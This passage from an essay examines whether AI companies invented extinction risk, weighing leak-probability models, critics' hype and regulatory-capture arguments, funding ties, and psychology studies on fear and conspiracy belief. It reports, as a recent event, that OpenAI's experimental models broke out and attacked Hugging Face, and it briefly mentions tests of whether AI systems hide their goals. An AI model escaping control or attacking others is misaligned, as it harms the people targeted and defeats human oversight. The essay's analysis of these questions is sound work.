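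Grimes estimated p from three secrets that were eventually exposed. For each secret, he used a high estimate of how many people knew and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out.

- About 30,000 people worked at the US National Security Agency, whose mass surveillance Edward Snowden exposed after about 6 years. This gives a p of 4.09 in a million.
- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, lasted 25 years after the treatment became available. With 6,700 people, p is 4.20 in a million.
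- The FBI's laboratory had about 500 staff and kept using discredited forensic methods for 6 years after a colleague began to complain. Here p is 245 in a million.

Suppose that AI companies invented the danger of extinction, and that 2,000 of their researchers know it. The period from the one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 to the end of November 2026 is 3.5 years. With the lowest p, the chance that all 2,000 keep quiet for a year is 0.9919, so the yearly rate of leaks is about 0.0081. Multiplying that rate by 3.5 gives 0.0285, which makes L 2.8%. With the FBI's p, the same calculation gives 74%.

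The table repeats this for a smaller and a larger plot. The headcounts are only illustrations.

| Who would have to know | Number of people | Chance of a leak, lowest p | Chance of a leak, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few executives | 20 | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| The companies' researchers too | 2,000 | 2.8% | 74% |
| Many outside researchers too | 20,000 | 24% | 97% |

These figures are much less reassuring than the paper's reputation as a refutation of large conspiracies suggests. Grimes concluded that plots of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but that conclusion depends partly on the threshold he chose. He looked for the largest group that could keep its chance of exposure below 5%. Over five years, that was about 2,500 people, who would have a 95% chance of keeping their plot secret.

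Other readers found problems with the mathematics. In the original paper, the chance that a plot had already leaked could fall over time as its members died. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the error by adding up the changing leak rate over time. The results for plots of constant size, including the calculation above, didn't change.

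A more damaging objection in the same discussion was that three cases can't establish a general value of p when one gives a value about 60 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest. Using the lowest is cautious if the aim is to show that huge plots fail, but it doesn't help show whether a medium-sized one would. Grimes also acknowledged that p could be too high because all three secrets came out, and the best-kept secrets can't be in the sample.

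The formula also uses a yearly probability as its rate, so it never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people are involved. In the 2016 paper, drug companies with 714,000 staff could hide a cure for cancer for 3.17 years before the chance of exposure passed 95%. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks instead, and a plot by drug companies with about 887,000 staff lasted only 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit. The change hardly affects small plots, but it makes the two largest figures in the table too low.

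So the formula can't show that an AI plot would have leaked by now, but it does show how much a plot's secrecy depends on the number of people who would have to know. Grimes argued that scientific frauds need many participants, because other scientists would otherwise check the data and find the fraud. That argument is weaker for AI because outsiders often can't examine a company's unreleased models, though they can check the published arguments about why advanced AI might be dangerous. A few insiders could therefore exaggerate one alarming test result, but they would find it much harder to fool a whole research field about the general danger.

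What people have said after leaving AI companies is better evidence than any estimate of p. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit terms, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September. If the danger were a marketing invention, one would expect people like them to expose it, but both said the danger was real. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and added that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

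A determined believer could answer that Kokotajlo and Coxon are part of the scheme too. The theory would then have to expand to include people who gave up fortunes to harm the companies the scheme is supposed to enrich, which is the kind of growth Keeley warned about.

### The critics' best case

Most critics who call the warnings a corporate strategy are complaining about hype, distraction and regulatory capture, not alleging an elaborate conspiracy.

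Critics who complain about hype say that frightening claims are good advertising, because a system that might end civilisation sounds capable enough to do a company's routine work. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023) made this complaint about Altman, who often told interviewers that he was a little scared of his own work. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes an academic version of the argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He defines "deep hype" as promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can test them now, which lets companies keep attracting investment for much longer than ordinary hype would. His paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AI leaders, so it explains how such talk might attract money without measuring how much it has attracted. Some of the danger has also become easier to test because it is no longer distant or vague. In July,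 OpenAI's experimental models broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that already exist, whatever the executives really believe. She finds the timing suspicious because Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The coincidence is notable, but Amodei's stated reasons included the Hugging Face attack, which was also recent. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm, which counts against the view that its purpose was to raise them.

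Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives use a new tactic, drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that present ones look small. As evidence, he points out that official American and European documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society. But in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States.

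Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives saw the story working and opportunistically pushed it than that they agreed on it at a secret meeting. But he attributes the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. If the companies hoped to escape regulation in Europe, they also partly failed, because the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, including extra duties for the makers of the most powerful models.

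Kayser-Bril also says that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, to show how unusual the AI companies are. But it could equally show that telling people your product might kill them is usually bad for business.

The best evidence for regulatory capture is Altman's record. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models, a requirement that a rich company can meet more easily than a start-up. While he was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI lobbied European officials to lighten parts of the AI Act. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or wanted strict rules only for future systems. But listeners have evidence for concluding that OpenAI prefers whichever rules suit it at the time.

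### Profiting from a danger and inventing it

These complaints are all about what companies gain from the warnings, and a company can gain from a danger it didn't make up. Vaccine makers earned billions from Covid-19, so they had a motive to promote vaccination, but they didn't invent the pandemic. In surveys that Grimes cites, 13% of people in Britain and 17% in the United States wrongly believed that drug companies had used it as a ruse to push vaccination.

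Showing that AI companies invented the danger of extinction would require evidence that the idea began with them, or that they privately know it to be false. There is good evidence against the first. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. On average, the experts gave about a one-in-three chance that machines far more intelligent than people would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. DeepMind existed by then, but it was a small start-up with no product to promote.

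Nobody has published a memo in which executives admit that the danger is fake. The absence of such a memo matters more now than it would have a few years ago, because lawsuits and leaks have since exposed a great deal of OpenAI's private correspondence.

### Alexander's three arguments

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the matter is simple and calls the theories about a corporate plot "clearly false". He isn't neutral, since he helped Kokotajlo write a widely read forecast of AI catastrophe in 2025, but his arguments don't depend on trusting him and are worth examining in detail.

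**Outside experts are just as worried.** This argument works only if experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, and if they wouldn't be so worried had the companies made the danger up. Alexander leaves the second premise unstated.

For the first premise, Alexander relies on *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts. It covers people who had published at leading AI venues and answered in 2024. According to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation, and more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

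The previous year's survey of 2,778 people had less dramatic results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the 1,321 people who answered one version of the question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean more than three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. A large share of these researchers thought catastrophe was a serious possibility, though there was no consensus that it was likely.

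One of critics' two main objections to the survey is that only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 round took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have bothered to open it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a check for this kind of bias that compared how different groups responded. The check is sensible, but it can't show what the missing 85% thought about extinction.

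The other objection is to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk served as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was important to find out whether most researchers were concerned. Both can be right, because answers to a vague question can show that researchers are worried without showing whether they have good reasons.

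Alexander's premise is that outsiders are *just as* worried as insiders, so even a perfect survey of academics would establish only half of it. In Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.27 among academics, 3.57 among people working in industry and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

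In Field's survey, the people in industry were, if anything, slightly less worried than the academics. One would expect the opposite if the industry were spreading a fear it had invented. But only about 18 people in the sample worked in industry, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. Field also counted anyone doing AI work in industry, not just staff at the leading companies, and only 10% of the people he contacted responded.

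The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. They may be more worried because they have studied the problem, or they may have chosen the job because they were already worried. A more cynical explanation is that their careers depend on there being a danger. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

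Alexander's individual examples are stronger, although he wrongly says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander says a few lines earlier. More importantly, Hinton left his job so that he could warn people. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, backed Coxon's warning in September and spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

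Alexander's weaker premise, which he leaves unstated, is that academics' worry is independent of the companies. Academics read the news, take company grants and go to the same conferences, so their worry isn't completely independent. Tech Brew (2025) reported that a different survey of AI researchers ended with a complaint that a few powerful people were drowning out the range of opinion in the field. Company leaders could have influenced how worried outsiders are today in a way they couldn't have influenced the experts of 2012, so the older survey supports Alexander's conclusion better than the newer ones he uses.

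**The leaders gave these warnings before they had companies.** The premises of this argument are that the executives said the same things earlier and had no commercial reason to do so then. Both are well supported for Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who wasn't then working in technology, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety, which is close to what he asked for in September 2026.

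Altman's case is less clear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blog post in which he wrote that a machine pursuing some other goal might use up resources that humans need and wipe us out. He published the post in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, but by May he was proposing an AI laboratory to Musk, on the grounds that somebody other than Google should build the technology first. The danger was part of the case for founding the company. Altman may well have been sincere, but he can't have been as detached from commercial motives as Amodei was in 2013.

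This argument refutes the claim that executives made up the danger in 2023 to influence regulation, but not Kayser-Bril's claim, because people can believe something for years and then discover that it is useful.

**A plot like this would be stupid.** Alexander argues that competent executives wouldn't choose such a bad plan, so they probably didn't. The argument has some merit, since by September 2026 the warnings had lowered the companies' share prices and infuriated the president, and they could still lead to strict regulation. But the warnings didn't stop investment. After years of them, Belsunces Gonçalves notes, OpenAI completed the largest funding round that any private technology company had ever raised. Companies also sometimes adopt bad plans. This is the weakest of Alexander's arguments, because it requires guessing what an executive would consider clever.

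Together, the arguments make it very unlikely that companies invented the danger. Companies could still be exaggerating it, choosing convenient moments to mention it, or using it to get the rules they want. Alexander treats the different stories about corporate motives as one theory and rejects them all. But Lennard's version doesn't depend on what the executives believe, so evidence of their sincerity can't refute it.

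People who warn of AI catastrophe should also have to say what evidence would count against their claims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that AI safety has no standard argument or text for critics to respond to. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a stake in whether the warnings are believed, but their complaint is partly fair. If good behavior by an AI system is taken as evidence that it is hiding its intentions, and bad behavior as evidence of danger, no behavior could count against the warning. Someone who gives a warning can avoid this by saying in advance which test results would make them less worried.

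### Following the money in both directions

Suspicion of AI safety groups often starts with their funding, and much of what people say about it is true. The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to safety research, were also early investors in Anthropic, which builds AI.

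Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays many of them while they work on technology policy. Congress has long accepted fellows paid by outside organisations, and the grants were public. But a legislator's constituents might reasonably want to know that a donor with strong views on AI funds the programme that placed the office's AI adviser.

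Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, as Techdirt points out. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Whatever he intended, a pause would have held back his competitors while he caught up.

Some criticism of these ties comes from inside the movement. *What just happened?* describes a community that was deeply reluctant to challenge powerful institutions and hardly criticised the leading AI companies until recently. Shared funding and friendships are enough to explain that reluctance without any secret agreement, but the reluctance gave outsiders good reason to wonder whose side the safety groups were on.

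The other side has at least as much funding. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). It started with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more regulation.

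These donations are hard to reconcile with the theory that the industry invented the danger to get itself regulated. Much of the industry's political money has gone into preventing regulation, and Brockman was funding that effort while his company's chief executive warned about the risks. Companies and investors are openly spending against one another.

OpenAI has also used subpoenas to investigate who funds its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure, including Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and Johnston's Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was secretly behind its critics. That was a legitimate question, because Musk had a motive and a record of funding AI safety work. Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them. Johnston said that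 OpenAI had also demanded records of the group's conversations with journalists and congressional offices about the restructuring, which goes well beyond asking about funding. Small organisations can't easily afford to answer such demands, so critics had reason to see the subpoenas as intimidation.

People who apply the funding test only to safety groups or only to the industry will conclude that billionaires bought that side's message, whether it is fear of AI or reassurance about it. People who apply it to both will find that nearly everyone's claims need independent checking. The test can't show whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control. That takes evidence of how the systems behave, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which happened regardless of who pays the people who cite it.

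## Does hearing that AI is dangerous make people believe conspiracy theories?

People can hear an honest, well-supported warning and still conclude that somebody is plotting against them. A popular explanation in psychology is that fear makes people look for someone to blame. If this is right, anyone who describes AI as a threat to humanity will spread some conspiracy belief as a side effect.

The evidence that hearing AI is dangerous makes people believe conspiracy theories is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Fearful people tend to believe more conspiracy theories, but studies of whether fear leads to these beliefs have mostly found small effects or none. Experiments about AI have found larger effects, but they used questions that don't always distinguish ordinary worry from conspiracy belief.

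### From a threat to a culprit

Jan-Willem van Prooijen, a social psychologist at VU Amsterdam, calls his version of this explanation the *existential threat model*. By "existential threat" he means the anxiety or uncertainty that distressing events cause, which covers much more than the threat of extinction. As Fox, Williams and Hill explain in *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, the model holds that people who feel threatened pay closer attention to their surroundings and try to work out what is causing the threat. They may settle on an ordinary cause, and they arrive at a conspiracy theory only if they also have in mind a hostile group that could be responsible.

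Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone may want to know how that could happen. The usual answer is that companies can't precisely control what their systems learn to pursue, and that competition discourages them from slowing down. This explanation takes a while to understand, and it involves no one who wants the disaster. The claim that companies are doing it on purpose is quicker to understand, and it blames the people who run AI companies, whom most Americans already distrust.

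*The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) reviews research on what draws people to conspiracy theories and groups their motives into three needs.

People feel the strongest need to understand an event when information about it is missing or contradictory. Conspiracy theories offer a broad and consistent explanation, and they appeal more when an event is so large that a small cause seems unsatisfying. A mistake in training a computer program may seem too small to cause human extinction.

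People also need to feel safe and in control. Identifying a dangerous person can make a threat feel more manageable, and studies have found more conspiracy belief among people who feel anxious or powerless. Few people who hear warnings about AI catastrophe have any say over what AI companies build.

The last need is to belong and to think well of oneself and one's group. A conspiracy theory lets people blame powerful outsiders for their group's losses, and people on the losing side of politics seem more likely to believe such theories. Someone who has lost a job to AI, or whose town council has approved an unwanted data center, might find one appealing even if they don't fear human extinction.

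Douglas and colleagues doubted that conspiracy theories satisfy these needs, partly because reading about a plot tends to leave people feeling powerless, as it did in Jolley and Douglas's experiments. They also noted that most participants in such experiments were students or survey panelists who weren't particularly threatened or disadvantaged. The theories might do more to satisfy these needs in people who are.

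### Does the fear come first?

If losing control makes people believe in conspiracies, making people feel less in control should increase belief. Douglas and colleagues cited experiments in which it did. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, then combined published and unpublished studies and found an average difference between groups of −0.05 standard deviations (d = −0.05), which is practically zero and not statistically significant. How researchers threatened people's sense of control made no difference.

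In that analysis, the expected effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they asked about secret plots in general. A warning about AI might therefore make a particular story about AI companies more believable without making the listener more prone to believe in conspiracies generally.

Something similar seems to happen after real disasters. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, found that tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracy theories about the weather, and that changes in their sense of control predicted changes in those beliefs. A tornado takes away far more control than any laboratory task, so some of the experiments may have failed because they were too mild.

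Control is only part of feeling safe. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies of three needs, with 137,406 participants. The correlation with conspiracy belief was .16 for needs related to security, .14 for understanding and .16 for social needs. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. At .16, one measure accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The relationships were even weaker in experiments but didn't disappear.

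Anxiety may also matter less than people's view of the world. Bowes and colleagues found a correlation of .19 between anxiety and conspiracy belief, according to Fox and colleagues, and .39 for the belief that the world is dangerous, according to Biddlestone and colleagues. The higher figure partly reflects overlap, because someone who thinks the world is full of dangerous people already believes part of a typical conspiracy theory. In CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*, the strongest risk factor was perceived discrimination, which is closer to resentment than to fear.

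Correlations can't show whether fear leads to conspiracy belief or the other way round, so Fox and colleagues followed 970 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain through seven monthly surveys. They compared each person's distress and conspiracy belief with that person's usual levels. If distress causes conspiracy belief, people who are more distressed than usual one month should believe more conspiracy theories the next. They registered 15 predictions in advance, and the results supported only one, a small effect of anxiety on belief.

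They also tested van Prooijen's condition about a hostile group. If he is right, stress should have done more to strengthen the belief that China created Covid-19 as a weapon among people who saw the Chinese government as a threat. The results didn't support that prediction either.

This study is only indirect evidence about AI, because general stress is different from fear of one particular danger. Liekefett and colleagues came closer by asking people directly about existential threat. According to Fox and colleagues, the Liekefett team surveyed 405 people over two months and 1,012 over 18 months, and feeling threatened did not lead to more conspiracy belief later in either group. But surveys weeks apart could miss a suspicion that forms within minutes of hearing a warning, which experiments are better at detecting.

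### Experiments with imaginary apps

In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) tested the threat explanation on AI in four studies with 1,897 participants. They expected conspiracy belief to depend on perceived autonomy (how far people think an AI system acts without human instruction) and perceived interdependence (how far people think the system's interests match those of its users). They reasoned that a more autonomous system could do more damage in the wrong hands and might even reject commands, while a system that serves someone else might be used against the person relying on it.

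The first study was a survey in which 300 Americans rated ten conspiracy statements about AI from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average rating was 3.17. People who saw AI as more autonomous agreed more (r = .32), and people who thought its interests matched ours agreed less (r = −.19).

Belief in a plot was not significantly related to how intelligent people considered AI (r = .09) or how transparent they considered it (r = .00). The result for transparency is surprising because Yeung of RAND had expected conspiracy theories to fill the gaps in people's understanding of AI. Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Towards AI*, did find more fear of AI among people who thought explanations of its decisions were hard to get. Perhaps systems that people can't understand frighten them without making them suspect a plot. But Zhao and colleagues asked about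 things like whether ordinary people can understand AI's decisions, so their result doesn't show whether secretive *companies* arouse suspicion.

The other three studies were experiments. In Study 2, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an imaginary AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Zhao and colleagues randomly varied whether ShopWise needed instructions from users, and whether it aimed to maximise the interests of users or of the app's developers. Participants then rated five conspiracy statements, such as that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information and control society. Study 3 did the same with ChatBanker, a banking app's chatbot that served either users or the bank. Study 4 repeated the shopping experiment with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China.

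The table gives the average agreement with the conspiracy statements, again from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Low autonomy | High autonomy | AI serves users | AI serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, shopping, US | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Study 3, banking, US | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Study 4, shopping, US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both descriptions had an effect every time. The effect of autonomy in Study 2 was more than half a standard deviation, far larger than the average effect in the research on lost control. The effect was smaller in Study 3, where the description also changed people's perception of the AI's autonomy much less. That is what one would expect if perceived autonomy caused the effect.

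But every average in the table is below 4, the neutral point. Even the people who read about the most suspicious apps tended to disagree that there was a plot, though less firmly than the others, so the results don't show ordinary people becoming conspiracy theorists.

The descriptions may also have suggested part of the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge presenting the threat from autonomy as a privacy threat. Someone who has just read about an app that can learn about its users without being told anything has a fairly good reason to agree that it collects personal information. People who read that an AI serves the bank's interests have likewise learned that a powerful organisation is using it for its own benefit, so they only have to add the secrecy and the wish to control society.

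#### Did the feeling of threat cause the belief?

Zhao and colleagues also asked how much people worried that AI like this would harm society. If threat is the reason why autonomy increases conspiracy belief, autonomy should increase the worry, and the worry should account for at least part of the increase in belief. Statisticians call this mediation. The results varied:

- In Study 2, threat helped explain the effect of autonomy but not the effect of whose interests the AI served.
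- In Study 3 it was the other way round.
- In Study 4, threat helped explain both.

Zhao and colleagues then combined all four studies and concluded that threat helped explain the effects of both autonomy and shared interests. In their table of combined results, however, more autonomous AI made people feel less threatened, and AI that shared their interests made them feel more threatened. Both results are the opposite of what the researchers predicted and what the individual experiments found. Somebody most likely swapped the labels of the two sets of results, because swapping them back makes the numbers fit the experiments well. If so, the conclusion stands, and threat accounts for about a third of the effect of autonomy and three-fifths of the effect of shared interests.

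Even so, Zhao and colleagues measured how threatened people felt but did not vary it separately. Someone who decides that ShopWise is part of a plot will also feel more threatened by it, which would produce the same statistics.

#### The United States and China

Americans believed the conspiracy statements more than Chinese participants did, and Zhao and colleagues found that Americans' greater concern about privacy helped explain the gap. They had predicted that this concern would also make autonomy matter more to Americans, but the effect of autonomy didn't differ significantly between the countries. Whose interests the AI served had a larger effect in China, where it explained about 14% of the variation in belief, than in the United States, where it explained only 1%.

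Chinese participants also saw the app as more autonomous than Americans did, but were less suspicious of it, so perceived autonomy doesn't lead to the same level of suspicion everywhere. The effect may have been small among Americans because they assume a company's app serves the company, whatever they read about it, but the study didn't test this.

### When worry counts as conspiracy belief

All these results depend on the statements that participants rated. Half of the ten statements in Study 1 described plots by people, such as governments and corporations, and the other half described plots by AI itself, such as "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". The shorter scale in the experiments also included both kinds.

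Zhao and colleagues merged the two kinds of statement because people who agreed with one kind usually agreed with the other (r = .78). This strong correlation doesn't show that the two beliefs are the same, because someone who is very worried about AI may agree with almost any statement in which AI does something bad, whoever is responsible. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a single underlying belief could account for all ten answers, and the results were mixed. One of the three measures of fit, for which lower is better, was .135, above the limit of .08 that Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) set for their own scale in *Dark Future*.

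The difference between the plotters matters when studying catastrophe warnings. Zhao and colleagues describe their second type of conspiracy theory as the idea that AI itself may eventually control humanity. Many AI researchers warn about the same thing, at least when it is stated that briefly. The statement about monitoring goes further by giving the AI an intention, but some researchers also test whether AI systems hide their goals from the people who train them. Few people would call these researchers conspiracy theorists for looking for this kind of scheming.

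Lin and colleagues' study has the same problem on a larger scale. They developed the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale with 788 Turkish volunteers recruited through internet forums and social networks. The volunteers were 25 years old on average, and about half were university students. The researchers narrowed 49 statements to 30, covering global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, the arms race, and personal relationships.

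One of the original 49 statements was that AI systems "will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". It involves no conspirators or secret, and the heads of several AI companies might agree with it. Another, in its revised form, was that a "handful of humans will be the power behind an AI-controlled world order". That is much closer to a conspiracy theory, although it is a prediction and the handful might take power openly.

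Three of the results suggest that the scale measures a good deal of ordinary worry.

The scale's scores correlate more strongly with fear of AI than with general conspiracy belief. The correlations were .56, .62 and .65 for three kinds of AI anxiety, and .51 for general conspiracy belief. Some difference is expected because the anxiety questions are also about AI. But Lin and colleagues also consulted research on AI concerns when they wrote their statements, including the paper that introduced the anxiety scale, so some of the overlap was built in. The correlation of .51 is still substantial, so the scale does seem to detect some real conspiracy belief.

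More educated people scored higher, with an average of 3.75 out of 5 for those with a graduate education and 3.51 for those who had finished only high school. By contrast, Douglas and colleagues found that conspiracy belief usually goes with less education. The difference in scores is small, and it wasn't statistically significant for the statements on global control or for a five-statement short version, so it is weak evidence. But we would expect such a difference if educated people had read more about AI and found more to worry about.

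Most respondents leaned towards agreement. The average was about 4 out of 5 for statements about the arms race and about 3.4 for those about global control, which sound most like a conspiracy theory. Many of the statements are probably common opinions, because if the scale measured only conspiracy belief, the typical respondent would be a mild conspiracy theorist.

*On the Usefulness of the Conspiracy Mentality Concept* (2024) cautions that questions about specific conspiracy theories also measure whatever else the theories contain, such as hostility to technology, and that answers depend on how plausible each theory is. Imhoff and Bertlich suggested that implausible theories make believers look like poor reasoners. If so, plausible statements may have attracted well-informed people in Turkey and made believers there look like better reasoners.

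Suppose researchers gave half their participants a warning about AI catastrophe, then measured everyone's belief in conspiracies with a scale that includes statements like the one about AI ruling humans. If the warned participants believed the warning, their scores would rise. The researchers would report that warnings spread conspiracy beliefs, even if nobody had become more suspicious of a secret plot.

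The mistake could also affect policy. Lin and colleagues suggest that governments could use their scale to identify people's conspiracy tendencies and design programmes to stop such theories from spreading. A government that did so might try to correct people who share Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI is dangerous.

### A better set of questions

A good conspiracy question should include a group of people, a secret and a harmful aim. Older general scales do this quite well. One statement that Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2023) quote in *The Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale-5* is that a "small, secret group of people" makes all the major decisions in the world. For AI, an equivalent could be:

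*"The leaders of the biggest AI companies are secretly working together to build AI that will take power away from everyone else."*

Someone who fears that AI will escape control can reject this statement without contradiction. Researchers also need to know whether a warning has changed people's worry, their opinion of the companies, or both. They could ask about each in a separate question.

| What the statement should detect | Possible wording |
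|---|---|
| Worry about the danger | Advanced AI could escape human control and kill a very large number of people. |
| Belief that companies are reckless | AI companies are risking people's lives to stay ahead of their competitors. |
| Belief in a plot to cause harm | The leaders of the biggest AI companies are secretly working together to build AI that will take power away from everyone else. |
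| Belief in a hoax | A small group of powerful people secretly agreed to invent the danger of AI so that they could control the technology. |

A person who accepts a catastrophe warning might agree with the first two statements and reject the others. Someone who has taken the warning as proof of a plot would also agree with the third. The last statement is needed because Zhao's and Lin's scales are mainly about AI as a source of harm. People who think the danger is a hoax may score low on them, even though they also believe in a conspiracy.

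Researchers could check these questions on groups whose views they already know. Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement should score high on worry and low on belief in both plots. If they score high on belief in a plot, either the questions are badly worded or the signatories are more inclined to believe in plots than they seem.

Better wording can't solve every problem. If evidence of a secret agreement between AI companies emerged, people could agree with the third statement simply because they had read the news. People also disagree about what "take power away" means, so researchers would have to ask some participants to explain their answers. Still, even rough versions of these questions would improve on a single combined score. Zhao and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could start by analysing the statements about human plotters separately.

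### People who already suspect plots

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, avoided much of this difficulty by measuring conspiracy mentality with general statements that don't mention AI. They surveyed 298 Americans on their conspiracy mentality, personality and attitudes towards AI. People one standard deviation higher in conspiracy mentality were about a fifth of a standard deviation more negative about AI, after adjustment for age, gender and other personality traits.

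This suggests another reason fear of AI and conspiracy belief go together. People who already expect powerful groups to plot against them have an obvious reason to distrust a powerful new technology. Babiker and colleagues likewise found that belief in conspiracy theories predicted fear of AI among 281 people in Britain and 281 in the Arab world. Both studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first, but their results fit with suspicion causing fear at least as well as the reverse.

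If suspicion often comes first, one person could hear a warning about a technical danger while another hears the same warning as confirmation of what they have believed about powerful people for years. The warning would give the second person a new subject for their suspicions without making them more suspicious in general. It would still have been absorbed into a conspiracy narrative, which could spread to other people.

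However, the relationship is far too weak to justify dismissing people who dislike AI as conspiracy theorists. Conspiracy mentality explained only about 4% of the differences in attitudes beyond what age, gender and the other traits explained. Together, all the factors that Stein and colleagues measured explained 14%. They also stress that objections to AI are "not necessarily unjustified".

Conspiracy stories can change how people see AI, too. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, reports four experiments in which 2,201 participants either did or didn't read conspiracy theories about AI. The first experiment found no significant effect, but in the other three the theories made people see AI as more human. People who had read the theories also used more personal pronouns when talking with an AI system. This might in turn strengthen belief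 in a plot, because an AI that seems to have its own motives is easier to imagine as a plotter, but nobody has shown that this happens.

### Visible preparation

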